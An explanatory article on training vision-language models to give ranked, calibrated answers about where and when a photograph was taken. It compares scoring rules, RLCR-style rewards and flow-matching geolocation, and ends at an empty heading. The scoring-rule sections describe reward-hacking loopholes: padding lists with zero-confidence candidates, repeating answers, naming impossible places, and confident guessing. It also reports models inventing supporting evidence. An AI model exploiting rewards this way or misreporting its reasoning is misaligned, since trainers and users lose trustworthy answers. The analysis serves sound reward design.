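# Training vision-language models to give differential answers about where and when a photograph was taken

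## When a photograph does not settle where or when it was taken

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People show these models photographs and ask which country a road is in, which year a crowd gathered, or whether the picture under a headline shows the event in the headline. Investigators call finding where a photograph was taken geolocation and finding when it was taken chronolocation. Both practices are much older than AI. Frederick Cook offered a photograph as proof that he had reached the summit of Denali in 1906. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) recount in *GeoRC* that a later investigator matched the photograph to a different mountain, which helped to discredit him.

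VLMs have become good at working out where and when a photograph was taken, and the best name the right country nearly as often as champion human players do. Photographs that fit several places or dates about equally well remain a problem. A question is underdetermined when the available evidence fits more than one answer, and provenance questions (questions about a photograph's origin, mostly where and when) are often underdetermined at the level of detail the asker wants. A differential answer to such a question ranks the candidate origins, gives a probability for each, and identifies what would distinguish them.

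Developers could train a model to reply this way with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a rule scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One property worth rewarding is calibration, the agreement between the model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. When a calibrated model names places with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct.

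### Is it real, is it old, and where is it from?

Anyone checking a photograph faces three separate questions: whether it is authentic, meaning that a camera recorded it and nobody has altered it since; whether somebody has published it before; and where and when it was taken. People can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. In 2021 a picture circulated of people packed into an aircraft, supposedly an Indian plane evacuating them from Kabul. Fact-checkers established that it showed a US plane in the Philippines in 2013. A forgery detector could have correctly passed that picture even though its caption was false.

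The example comes from *Image, Tell me your story!* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024), which tried to automate the routine that fact-checkers follow. The paper organises this routine by the "five pillars" of image verification from Shaydanay Urbani's handbook for journalists, First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*. The pillars are provenance (whether anyone used the image before), source (who took it), date (when), location (where) and motivation (why). Provenance has a narrower meaning here than in "provenance question", which covers a photograph's origin generally. The paper handles authenticity, which is not one of the five pillars, as a separate step.

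Provenance comes first because an earlier publication can answer several of the other questions at once. The usual tool is reverse image search, which takes an image as the query and looks for matching or similar images in a large database. Tonglet and colleagues collected 1,676 images from fact-checks published in India, Kenya and South Sudan. Of the articles, 86% mentioned reverse image search and about 2% mentioned geolocation techniques. The 86% figure probably overstates how useful searching is, since fact-checkers publish the cases they solve. When the researchers ran Google's search engine on test pictures known to have earlier versions online, it found usable pages for only 66%.

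The image file rarely helps either. Cameras record the time, and sometimes the coordinates, in the file, but most social media platforms remove this information on upload. A post's timestamp gives the date of the upload, which may be years after the photograph was taken. For a holiday photograph that nobody has posted, or an old print, the only evidence is what the picture shows.

### Copies, other views of the scene, and look-alikes

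First Draft describes the results of a reverse image search as "matching or similar images", a phrase that covers three kinds of image. A copy is the same photograph published elsewhere, perhaps cropped or recompressed. Another photograph of the same scene shows the same place or event, but was taken with a different camera or at a different moment. A look-alike resembles the photograph in question but shows a different place or event.

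A copy of the photograph, another photograph of the same scene, and a look-alike from somewhere else differ greatly in their value as evidence. A copy limits the date, since a picture found on a page from 2015 cannot show an event of 2021. Its caption may still be wrong, because people repost each other's pictures with new stories attached. Another photograph of the same scene can settle the place, because a checker can match rooflines, kerbs and hills one by one, but it often does little to establish the date. A look-alike settles neither. If anything, it is evidence that the question is underdetermined, because it shows that at least one other place produces such a picture. Look-alikes also come with captions, and a model that mistakes one for a copy picks up a complete, specific and false account of where and when the photograph was taken.

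### What a clue is worth

Radu Casapu won the 2025 world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of Street View images. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how he locates a picture of a road using only what is in the frame. A house in the distance has white walls and a red hipped roof, so this is probably Spain or Portugal. The trees look like eucalyptus, which suggests northern Portugal or Galicia, the Spanish region just across the border. The signposts are flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly answers Galicia.

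Bayes' rule shows what each of those clues contributed. Write $G$ for Galicia, $N$ for northern Portugal and $e$ for a clue. In its odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(G \mid e)}{P(N \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid G)}{P(e \mid N)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(N)}$$

The term on the far right is the prior odds, how much more plausible Galicia was than northern Portugal before anyone considered the clue. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the clue in Galicia divided by the probability of seeing it in northern Portugal. Multiplying the two gives the new odds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses, evidence affects the comparison only through the likelihood ratio. A clue does not change the odds just because it is striking or clearly present.

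A blue sky is about as probable over Galicia as over northern Portugal, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and seeing one barely changes the odds between them. Talreja and colleagues found that the VLM Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white clouds as a sign that a photograph was taken in Victoria, Australia. The photograph was taken in Australia, but the sky was not evidence of that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the house and trees fit Galicia and northern Portugal equally well, and that flat, wide signposts appear in 30% of Galician road scenes and 2% of northern Portuguese ones. If these are the only two candidates and they start at even odds, seeing such a signpost makes the odds 15 to 1 for Galicia, a probability of about 94%. But if the photograph came from a friend who spent four days in northern Portugal for every day in Galicia, the prior odds for Galicia are 1 to 4 and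 the final odds are 15 to 4, a probability of about 79%.

Clues multiply in this way when they are independent of each other given the place. Two identical signposts on one stretch of road are not independent. Once we see the first, we would expect the second in either country, so counting the second as well would inflate the odds fifteenfold without new evidence.

In Casapu's reasoning, the signposts point to Spain, and the eucalyptus narrows the location to Galicia. The same eucalyptus was useless for choosing between Galicia and northern Portugal. A discriminating clue is one that is much more probable under one candidate than under the others, so whether a clue is discriminating depends on which candidates are being compared. A model's answer therefore has to name those candidates to convey how strong the evidence is.

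A photograph can also fit several dates, and the date is often harder to settle than the place. In a known place, the length and direction of a shadow show the sun's height and bearing. But the sun reaches nearly the same height and bearing on two dates every year, such as around 20 April and around 22 August. Foliage might distinguish April from August, but identifying the year requires other evidence, such as a shopfront that changed hands or a weather record.

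### Evidence the picture lacks and knowledge the model lacks

If the signposts are cropped out of Casapu's photograph, nobody can do much better than even odds between the two regions, however much they know, because the evidence is missing from the image. With the signposts left in, the photograph is decisive, but someone who has never learned how Spanish and Portuguese signposts differ is still stuck at even odds. The two cases look identical from outside.

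Missing knowledge can also make a model overconfident. Given a photograph of a rural road in Czechia, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a white roadside post with an orange reflector as its most definitive clue and concluded that the road was in Germany. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model treated a modest likelihood ratio as enormous. Talreja and colleagues observe that human experts tend to keep several countries open after a clue like that and use the next clue to narrow them down.

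Sometimes the detail is in the image but the model does not pick it up. The experts in the same study used distant snow poles, the length of dashes along a road's edge, and the striped ends of a bridge, all of which the models missed. The researchers suspect that the models lose fine detail when they encode the image. They also shrank two pictures to 256 by 256 pixels and showed them to the VLM Gemma 3. Its guesses changed from North Dakota to Kharkiv and from Vermont to the Cotswolds, although people could still make out the power lines and road signs. Two pictures are limited evidence, but they do show that a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether the photograph itself is ambiguous.

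A model that has not learned the signposts should report even odds, because that reflects its uncertainty, but further training can teach it the signposts, which would not help with the cropped version. A trainer who treats doubt as the ideal answer to both pictures rewards the model for not learning. A reasonable first test is whether an expert can settle the question from the same frame, though a model may also detect things that experts do not.

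### The parts of a differential answer

Doctors already have a format for this problem, the differential diagnosis. It lists the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and the doctor revises it as results come in. According to *Retrospective diagnosis of a famous historical figure*, medicine before the 19th century diagnosed symptoms and had no concept of weighing one disease against another. *Paediatric Medical Imaging and Radiation Therapy* traces the modern practice, if not the name, to William Osler's 1892 textbook. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) says that clinicians should share the working diagnosis with the patient and explain how uncertain it is.

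A written differential can be a simple table. The one in the case report *Definitive diagnosis of pulmonary parasitic infection via cytomorphology and histopathology* has columns for the candidate disease, the evidence for it and the evidence against it. For tuberculosis, it lists a cavity in the lung and coughed-up blood as evidence for, and negative tuberculosis tests as evidence against.

Carried over to photographs, a differential answer has four parts:

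- candidates, each a specific place, date or event, ranked from most to least probable;
- a probability for each candidate;
- a share of probability for "none of these";
- the evidence that separates the candidates, both the clues already in the picture and the missing ones that would decide the matter.

Talreja and colleagues came fairly close to asking their expert players for differential answers. They told the experts to note when a clue helps only slightly, and to end by stating whether the remaining uncertainty spans a city, a country or a group of countries. They did not ask for numerical probabilities or for a "none of these" share.

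The share kept for answers not on the list is the part people are most likely to leave out and the hardest to get right. Probabilities worked out by comparing listed candidates hold only if the true answer is on the list, so the 94% for Galicia was a ceiling. If the answer keeps back 10% for everywhere else, Galicia drops to about 84% and northern Portugal gets 6%. Bayes' rule does not supply the 10% because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there is almost never a way to calculate how probable the evidence would be if the truth were something nobody has thought of. The figure has to be calibrated from experience of how often the true place was missing from similar lists.

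The trial protocol *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* cites research in which misdiagnosis was most common when the doctor had never considered the right disease. Without it in mind, doctors explained away the findings that did not fit. James Hays, one of the researchers behind *GeoRC*, suspects something similar in VLMs. He told Georgia Tech that he believes they recognise a country first, for many reasons at once, and then go "hunting for evidence to support that", some of it invented. If he is right, the evidence in a model's differential answer could be as unreliable as the reasons it now gives for a single guess, and asking for more candidates would not fix it.

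### Four replies to a cropped photograph

Suppose a user sends a VLM the road picture with the signposts cropped out and asks where it is.

The model might reply, "This is a rural road in Galicia, in north-western Spain." This is correct and would get full marks if graded on location alone. But the user cannot tell that the model chose almost at random. If the picture is about to run with a news story in which the country matters, the user will print the location with more confidence than the photograph justifies. Doctors also sometimes give a single answer without mentioning the alternatives. In the vignette study *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, 47% of participants mentioned only the most likely diagnosis in a written case about a change in bowel habit.

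Or it might reply, "This appears to be somewhere in southern Europe, though it is difficult to be certain." The main appeal of this answer is that it is almost impossible to get wrong. But the user learns less than the picture shows, since the house and trees narrow the location to one corner of the Iberian peninsula, and gets no hint about what to look for next.

A refusal such as "I can't determine the location from this image" does not mislead anyone about the country, but it omits everything the picture does show. It doesn't help a user who only wanted to know whether the road could be in Greece.

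The differential answer is a few lines longer: "Galicia in Spain and northern Portugal are about equally likely, at roughly 45% each. The other 10% is for somewhere else, such as the coast further east in northern Spain, where eucalyptus also grows. The white walls, red hipped roof and trees fit both main regions. A signpost would probably settle it, because flat, wide ones are common in Spain and not in Portugal. A number plate or any writing would also help. Is there an uncropped version?"

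A user who needs only the rough region can stop at this reply. An editor knows not to name a country yet. Anyone willing to search can look for a specific object on Street View in two regions instead of the whole world. The reply is longer, however, and its 45% is useful only if the model is calibrated, which can't be checked from a single answer.

A differential answer also does not have to sound doubtful. If the user finds the original photograph, with the signposts back in the frame, the honest answer is Galicia at about 84%, with northern Portugal much less likely, and the model can say so in one sentence.

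## Which scoring rules reward an honest ranked answer

To train a model to give differential answers with reinforcement learning, a trainer needs a scoring rule that gives those answers the highest score. Most commonly used rules don't, and arithmetic is enough to work out which answers each one rewards instead.

Suppose a photograph fits country A with probability 0.5, country B with 0.3 and country C with 0.15, and the remaining 0.05 covers everywhere else. The model has worked out these probabilities correctly, meaning that half of all photographs like this one come from A, and so on. The arithmetic is the same whether the doubt comes from a cropped signpost or from something the model never learned. Since the model can't know which country is the true one, we compare answers by their expected score, which is the sum of an answer's scores in each case, weighted by the probability of that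 case. An honest answer states the probabilities the model holds.

### Right-or-wrong marking

The most common rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If A has a 50% chance of being correct and B has a 30% chance, naming A earns 0.5 points on average, naming B earns 0.3, and "I don't know" earns 0. A differential answer earns at most as much as naming A alone, if the marker takes its top candidate as the answer, and a stricter marker may fail it for hedging. The model therefore learns to name only A.

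In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the confident falsehood that survives training to this kind of marking. They prove that under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes, because at least one answer has some chance of being correct and "I don't know" has none. Adding a search tool doesn't change the result, because guessing still scores better on average whenever the search fails to settle the question, as with any photograph that has no earlier copy online. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

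*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

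Examiners have long had a remedy, which is to take points off for mistakes. Choose a threshold $t$, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has the expected score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.25 a mistake costs a third of a point, and naming A is worth 0.33. At 0.5 naming A ties with abstaining. At 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points and naming A is worth −1, so the model should keep quiet.

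Kalai and colleagues add that the question should include the penalty for a mistake, so that one model can guess when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high. When they tried this on four leading models, all four averaged below zero at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had refused every question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports, however, that models can learn from stated thresholds.

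When a photograph fits several countries, though, a model scored with a penalty can name A, abstain, or give a vaguer answer, and it still earns nothing for ranking B and C. At a threshold of 0.75, "A or B" has probability 0.8 and an expected score of 0.2 points if the marker accepts it as correct. If all the candidates are in Europe, "somewhere in Europe" is certain to be right and earns the full point. Kalai and colleagues regard some of this vagueness as desirable. Their example of a good answer to a question about a birthday is "Sometime in autumn" when the exact date would be a bluff. But the marking scheme doesn't distinguish sensibly vague answers from useless ones, and they acknowledge that it ignores the size of errors and degrees of uncertainty. A trainer who used it for photographs would need a separate rule about how specific an answer must be.

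### One pin on a map

Geolocation tests usually score a model by how far its coordinates are from the true location, without defining what counts as correct. This gives some credit for near misses, but it can also make the best answer a place that no evidence supports.

Suppose a photograph is equally likely to have been taken at any of three places, each 1,000 km from the other two. A pin on one of them is exactly right one time in three and 1,000 km off otherwise, so its expected error is 667 km. A pin at the centre of the triangle they form is never right, but it scores better on average distance because it is always 577 km off.

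GeoGuessr uses a curve instead of raw distance. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, recorded results from the game and worked out that its score on the world map is approximately

$$\text{score}(x) = 5000\, e^{-x/1492.7}$$

where $x$ is the error in kilometres. The score halves about every 1,034 km. By the calculation in *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), which tests VLM agents with a nearly identical formula, pinning a New York photograph to San Francisco earns 313 points out of 5,000 and pinning it to New Delhi earns 2. The curve flattens out with distance, so a guess that is already far off loses little by being further off, and this makes gambling on one place more attractive. In the triangle the centre still wins, narrowly.

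| How the marker scores the pin | Pin at the centre | Pin on one of the three places |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 577 km | 667 km |
| Median distance over many such photographs | 577 km | 1,000 km |
| Average squared distance | 333,000 km² | 667,000 km² |
| GeoGuessr formula, average | 3,396 points | 3,372 points |
| Share within 200 km ("right region") | 0% | 33% |
| Share within 750 km ("right country") | 100% | 33% |

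All of these measures except squared distance are in current use, and *X Marks the Spot* (2026), which presents a geolocation system, reports all the current ones. The last row is the oddest because, by convention, a guess within 750 km counts as the right country. The pin at the centre therefore gets full credit for the country even if it lies in the sea or in a fourth country that the picture rules out.

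The GeoGuessr result depends on the size and shape of the triangle. Once the sides exceed about 1,130 km, a pin on one of the places scores better than a pin between them. With two equally likely places, the midpoint never wins under the GeoGuessr formula, and it ties with both ends when scored by average distance. When scored by squared distance, the in-between point wins however far apart the places are.

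In the running example, A has half the probability, which is enough to make it the best place for the pin under most of these rules. If we treat each country as a single spot, moving the pin 100 km away from A adds 100 km to the error in half of all cases and saves at most 100 km in the other half, so no other pin has a lower average distance. A is also the best pin under the GeoGuessr formula. Under squared distance, however, if A, B and C sit at the corners of the 1,000 km triangle and we set aside the 5% for elsewhere, the best pin lies 418 km from A. So a model trained on distance or on GeoGuessr scores should place its pin sensibly when one candidate dominates. When several candidates are close together and similarly likely, it may place the pin between them, in a spot that matches none of them, and this is when a user most needs to hear about them all.

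Someone who has to send a single search party might reasonably choose the centre. But a pin doesn't show why the model put it there, and a reader will take it as a claim about that spot. If the model instead reports its probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, readers can calculate the best pin for their own purpose, which they couldn't do from a pin alone because the probabilities can't be recovered from it. Distance scoring also leaves no room for abstention. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, an invalid response scores 0, so a model does better by placing a pin anywhere on the globe than by declining to answer.

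### Paying for honest confidence

Asking for probabilities and rewarding the model with the probability it gave to the true country also fails to favor an honest answer. The honest answer scores 0.5 half the time, 0.3 three times in ten and so on, for an average of 0.365. Putting all the probability on A scores 1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. *SanSi* (2026) makes the equivalent point that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards train the answer but not the probability, because the expected reward is highest with all the probability on one option.

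A proper scoring rule is one under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score. It is strictly proper if no other probabilities do as well. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for forecasts in 1950. In the form that *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) gives, where a higher score is better, an answer that assigns probability $q(a)$ to each option $a$ scores

$$2\,q(\text{truth}) - \sum_a q(a)^2$$

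The subtracted sum penalizes concentrating probability. An answer that puts everything on A loses a full point to this penalty and gains one point on average, so its expected score is 0. The honest answer has an expected score of 0.365, which is higher than that of any other set of probabilities.

A model that reasons in text can't easily put a number on every possible answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore ask for one answer and one confidence $q$. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

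$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual mark for correctness. The second is a Brier penalty for misstated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2\,\right] = 2pq - q^2$$

This is largest when $q$ equals $p$, where it equals $p^2$. Naming A with a confidence of 0.5 is therefore worth 0.25. A confidence of 0.95 reduces that to 0.0475, and a confidence of 1 reduces it to 0. Naming B with its true probability of 0.3 is worth 0.09. The best answer is the most likely country, stated with its true probability. Damani and colleagues prove this in general.

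Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the model would do best to name a place that is certainly wrong and give it a confidence of 0. Answering "the surface of the Moon" with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and incurs no penalty, while answering A with a confidence of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of 0.25. Adding the mark for correctness makes A the better answer.

This fix does not work with every proper rule. The logarithmic score, the other standard choice, penalises an answer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With this penalty in place of the Brier penalty (using natural logarithms), answering A at 0.5 earns $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, while answering the Moon at 0 earns 0. By this arithmetic, the model should answer honestly only when its best candidate is above about 65%, and otherwise give an absurd answer. A larger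 bonus for correctness would lower that threshold but not remove it, because for unlikely answers the logarithmic penalty shrinks more slowly than the chance of earning the bonus. Damani and colleagues show that the guarantee extends to other proper rules whose penalties are bounded.

This failure reflects a general limit on proper scoring rules. They guarantee honesty about a question someone else has fixed, such as which of these countries is correct. In RLCR the model chooses its own question by choosing which answer to rate, so the reward must also be highest when it chooses the useful question.

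RLCR never makes abstaining worthwhile. Saying "I don't know" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, while an answer with an honest confidence of $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, which is above 0 for any $p$ above 0. For a photograph of bare sand, the best response might be a country name at 3%, with an expected reward of 0.0009. This misleads nobody as long as the reader sees the confidence, though Kalai and colleagues point out how unnatural it can sound: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." A trainer who prefers that the model abstain has to reward abstaining. A reward of 0.25 would make it the better choice whenever the model's best candidate fell below 0.5.

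The RLCR reward is also closely related to the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. In an equivalent version of their scheme, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $t$. Suppose the model states a confidence $q$, and the marker counts its answer only if $q$ is above $t$ and otherwise treats it as an abstention. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, the score is

$$qc + \frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

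This is half the RLCR reward plus a constant, so it favours the same answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over thresholds in the same way and gets $2qc - q^2$, which is exactly the RLCR reward. A single stated confidence therefore serves readers with any tolerance for error. If A is given at 0.5, the cautious editor can ignore it while the curious holidaymaker accepts it.

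Neither of them hears about B, however. "A, 50%" leaves the other half of the probability unexplained, and RLCR pays nothing for explaining it.

### Paying for a list

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend the reward to several candidates. In Multi-Answer RLCR the model writes $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence, and earns

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

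where $c_i$ is 1 if candidate $i$ is correct. The model gets a point if the truth is anywhere on the list and pays the average of the Brier penalties. With one candidate this is ordinary RLCR.

With three candidates, the model should list A, B and C, which together include the true country 95% of the time. A candidate with an honest confidence of $p$ has an expected penalty of $p(1-p)$, which gives 0.25 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.1275 for C. The average penalty is about 0.196, so the expected reward is 0.95 − 0.196, or about 0.754. Swapping C for a less likely country or misstating any of the confidences would lower the expected reward. This is the first reward so far that encourages a text-writing model to give something close to a differential answer.

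The reward does not depend on the order of the list, so a model that put C first at 0.15 would lose nothing. The confidences themselves give the ranking, and whatever they leave short of 1 is the share for "none of these". The researchers also give a separate reward for following the required format, and where only one answer can be correct, they withhold it if the confidences add up to more than 1. Honest confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 leave 0.05 for "none of these", although in one of their experiments the trained models tended to make the confidences add up to 1 anyway.

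If the model may choose the length of its list, averaging the penalties rewards it for padding the list with countries that it rates at 0%. Suppose it adds a fourth country that is certainly wrong, with a confidence of 0. The chance of having the truth on the list stays at 0.95, and the new candidate incurs no penalty. Dividing the same total penalty by four instead of three lowers the average to about 0.147 and raises the reward to about 0.803. With ten candidates, seven of them worthless, the reward is about 0.891.

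Padding the list with extra candidates also weakens the incentive to report honest probabilities. Overstating A at 0.95 instead of 0.5 adds 0.2025 to the total penalty. Averaged over three candidates, this lowers the model's score by 0.068 points, but over ten it lowers it by only 0.020.

Puri and colleagues avoid this loophole by using a prompt that requires exactly $K$ candidates, three in their main experiments. This makes the answers somewhat less flexible. A picture with a legible street sign still gets three candidates, two of them filler, and so does a picture that fits six countries equally well.

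A trainer who wanted lists of varying length could add up the Brier penalties instead of averaging them. Each honest candidate would then contribute $p^2$, as in RLCR, and the list of A, B and C would be worth 0.3625. A fourth candidate with no chance of being right would add nothing, but one with a 1% chance would add 0.0001, so the model would have a slight incentive to keep listing countries. Deducting 0.01 per candidate would stop it from including anything below 10%. C, at 0.15, contributes 0.0225 and would stay. The right deduction depends on how much a reader's time is worth, which can't be derived mathematically.

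A model could also inflate its score by repeating an answer. If it could write A three times, each with a confidence of a third, it would get three points whenever A was right. Its expected reward would be about 1.22, far above the 0.754 for answering honestly, even though the confidences add up to no more than 1. The researchers therefore cancel the reward when two answers are the same after normalisation, which removes differences in format.

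Mapping every candidate place onto a fixed set of non-overlapping places before scoring is safer than comparing names directly. A lenient marker could accept "Galicia", "north-western Spain" and "the region around Santiago" for the same photograph, which would give a model an incentive to list one place under several names. Requiring an exact match with one official name would remove that incentive, but it would also fail a model that wrote "Czech Republic" for "Czechia".

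### Why vagueness loses

With a fixed set of places, the trainer can score the probabilities the model assigns to all of them, so the logarithmic score becomes usable again. It was unsafe in RLCR because the model could gain by choosing an answer that was certainly wrong and rating it as unlikely. If the question is always "which of these countries?", one of them is always correct, and the model gains nothing by naming an impossible place.

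The logarithmic score is also convenient for comparing answers at different levels of detail. An answer's gain, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true country, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that country had before anyone looked at the picture. A gain of one bit means that the answer doubled the probability of the true country, and 0 means that the answer was no better than the starting point.

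Imagine a world of 50 countries that each supply 2% of photographs, 15 of them in Europe, so that Europe's share is 30%. A, B and C are all European, and so is whatever lies behind the 5% for elsewhere. Where an answer leaves countries unmentioned, they share its leftover probability equally. The honest differential then gains

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.02} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.02} + 0.15\log_2\frac{0.15}{0.02} + 0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.94} \approx 3.7 \text{ bits}$$

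The answer "somewhere in Europe" raises the probability of each European country from 2% to 6.7%, a gain of $\log_2(1/0.3)$, or about 1.7 bits. It is certain to be true but scores less than half as much. The table gives expected scores for these and other replies, along with Brier scores for the same 50 countries.

| Answer | Gain over the prior, in bits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 30%, C 15%, elsewhere 5% | 3.7 | 0.36 |
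| A, B or C equally, elsewhere 5% | 3.6 | 0.30 |
| A 50%, nothing about the rest | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| Somewhere in Europe | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| A 95% | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0.02 |
| A 99% | −0.5 | 0.01 |

Both rules rank the answers in the same order. Giving A a probability of 95% scores better than silence but much worse than naming the continent, and giving it 99% scores worse than silence. The rules differ most when the answer is a flat claim that the country is A. This scores 0 under the Brier rule, but its expected score under the logarithmic rule is minus infinity, because half the time the correct country had been given a probability of 0. A single such answer could outweigh everything else in a round of training, so a trainer using the logarithmic rule would have to cap the penalty or forbid probabilities of 0. Capping can make the rule slightly improper for probabilities near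 0 or 1.

The small gap between the top two rows suggests that most of the value comes from naming the right candidates. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses a version of the logarithmic score to reward models for listing possible answers without probabilities. For A, B and C, the probabilities add only 0.14 bits. They matter more when one candidate is much more likely than the others. If the true probabilities were 90%, 4% and 1%, treating the three as equal would lose about 1.2 bits and leave a reader thinking that no candidate stood out. According to the paper, the best list in such a case can omit the unlikely candidates, which is bad for a user who wanted to know about them.

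The right level of detail also depends on what the user will do with the answer. An editor who prints a country's name only when its probability is above 90% makes the same decision whether the model gives country A 50% or 60%. *Lazy Agents* draws on a general result that every decision problem has a proper scoring rule, which scores a stated belief by the value of the action it leads to. Such a rule is proper but not strictly proper, because different beliefs that lead to the same action get the same score. Adding a Brier or logarithmic score makes the total strictly proper. A trainer can therefore put extra weight on the decisions that matter to editors or other users without giving the model a reason to misstate its probabilities.

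### Clues and advice

All of these rules score only the names and probabilities in an answer. Suppose two models both answer A 50%, B 30% and C 15%. One model's explanation cites signposts that favour A, and the other's cites a blue sky that is equally common in all three countries. Both get the same score, as would a model that gave the same probabilities and invented a signpost. Training may still improve the model's private reasoning about clues, because sound reasoning tends to produce better probabilities, but the reward does not depend on whether the written explanation matches that reasoning or the picture.

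These rules also give no credit for advice on what to check next, such as a request for the uncropped photograph, although such advice can be very useful to the user. In the example, a detail that settled whether the country was A, B, C or somewhere else would provide about 1.6 bits of information on average, but suggesting that the user check it would not improve the model's score.

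## Vision systems that predict a spread of places or dates

The logarithmic score requires a probability for every possible place, which a model that writes text can't easily supply. Some computer-vision systems do, because they output a map of where the photograph could have been taken, or a range of years, instead of text. These systems can't explain their answers to a user, but they are the most direct evidence that a network can learn how much uncertainty a photograph leaves about where or when it was taken.

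### From similar photographs to cells on a map

IM2GPS, which James Hays and Alexei Efros published in 2008, compared a photograph with a large collection of pictures whose coordinates were known and found the most similar ones. Plotting these matches on a world map gives a rough spread of possible locations, which is tighter when most of the matches come from the same area. PlaNet, a 2016 system, instead divided the globe into a grid of cells and trained a neural network to give each cell a probability.

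So both systems could represent uncertainty, but researchers mostly judged them on their single best guess. A grid also has drawbacks. Every spot inside a cell gets the same probability, and ordinary classification training treats a guess in the neighbouring cell as just as wrong as one on another continent.

### How a random point becomes a likely place

Dufour, Picard and colleagues (2024), in *Around the World in 80 Timesteps*, did away with the cells. Their best system uses flow matching, a technique that image generators also use, to move random points across the surface of the Earth until they reach plausible locations. Each round of training goes as follows:

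1. Take a photograph $c$ with a known location $x_0$, and pick a random point $\epsilon$ anywhere on the globe.
2. Place a point $x_t$ part of the way along the shortest path over the surface from $x_0$ to $\epsilon$. The time $t$ runs from 0 at the true location to 1 at the random point.
3. Give the network the photograph, the point $x_t$ and a number for how far along the path it is. The network predicts the velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the point is moving towards $\epsilon$.
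4. Penalise the squared error of that prediction.

The network is not given $x_0$, and the same $x_t$ could lie on paths from many different places. Squared error is lowest when the network predicts the average of the possible velocities, weighted by how probable each starting place is given the photograph, so the network learns to represent ambiguity through this average.

To locate a new photograph, the system starts at a random point and follows the predicted velocities backwards in about 16 small steps. Different starting points can lead to different places. If a landscape fits Ireland and New Zealand equally well, a perfectly trained network would send half the starting points to each.

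The network can also give the probability density at any chosen spot $y$. It starts at $y$, follows the flow forwards to $t = 1$, and keeps track of whether neighbouring points are moving apart:

$$\ln p(y \mid c) = \ln\frac{1}{4\pi} + \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} \psi(x_t \mid c)\, dt$$

Here $\psi$ is the predicted velocity, and its divergence, $\operatorname{div} \psi$, is the rate at which neighbouring points separate. By the end of the flow, the points cover the sphere evenly, at a density of $1/(4\pi)$. If the points around $y$ spread far apart during the flow, they must have started close together, so the density at $y$ is high.

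### Localizability

From this density Dufour and colleagues calculate how far a photograph can be narrowed down, which they call its localizability. They define it as the negative entropy of the predicted distribution:

$$\text{Localizability}(c) = \int p(y \mid c)\,\log_2 p(y \mid c)\, dy$$

Localizability is −3.65 for a density spread evenly over the whole Earth, and it rises by 1 each time the same probability fits into half the area. A picture of the Eiffel Tower scores very high. A rural road in India scores low, because it could be almost anywhere in the country. For a featureless beach, the probability spreads along most of the world's coastlines, a sensible answer that a single pin could not express.

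Localizability reduces the whole map to one number, so it doesn't show what kind of uncertainty there is. A photograph that fits two distant districts equally well gets the same number as one that fits anywhere in a single district twice the size. The map distinguishes these two cases. For a picture taken inside an American football stadium in Maryland, the density had separate peaks around major cities with professional teams.

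Adding up the density separately over Galicia, northern Portugal and everywhere else would turn such a map into most of a differential answer, with two ranked candidates and a share for "none of these". But a density doesn't include reasons. The stadium map doesn't show whether team colours or a sponsor's name would settle the city, or whether the network used the seats, the turf or the roof. A separate system would have to find the discriminating clues, and its reasons might not match the ones behind the density.

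### Does the spread fit the facts?

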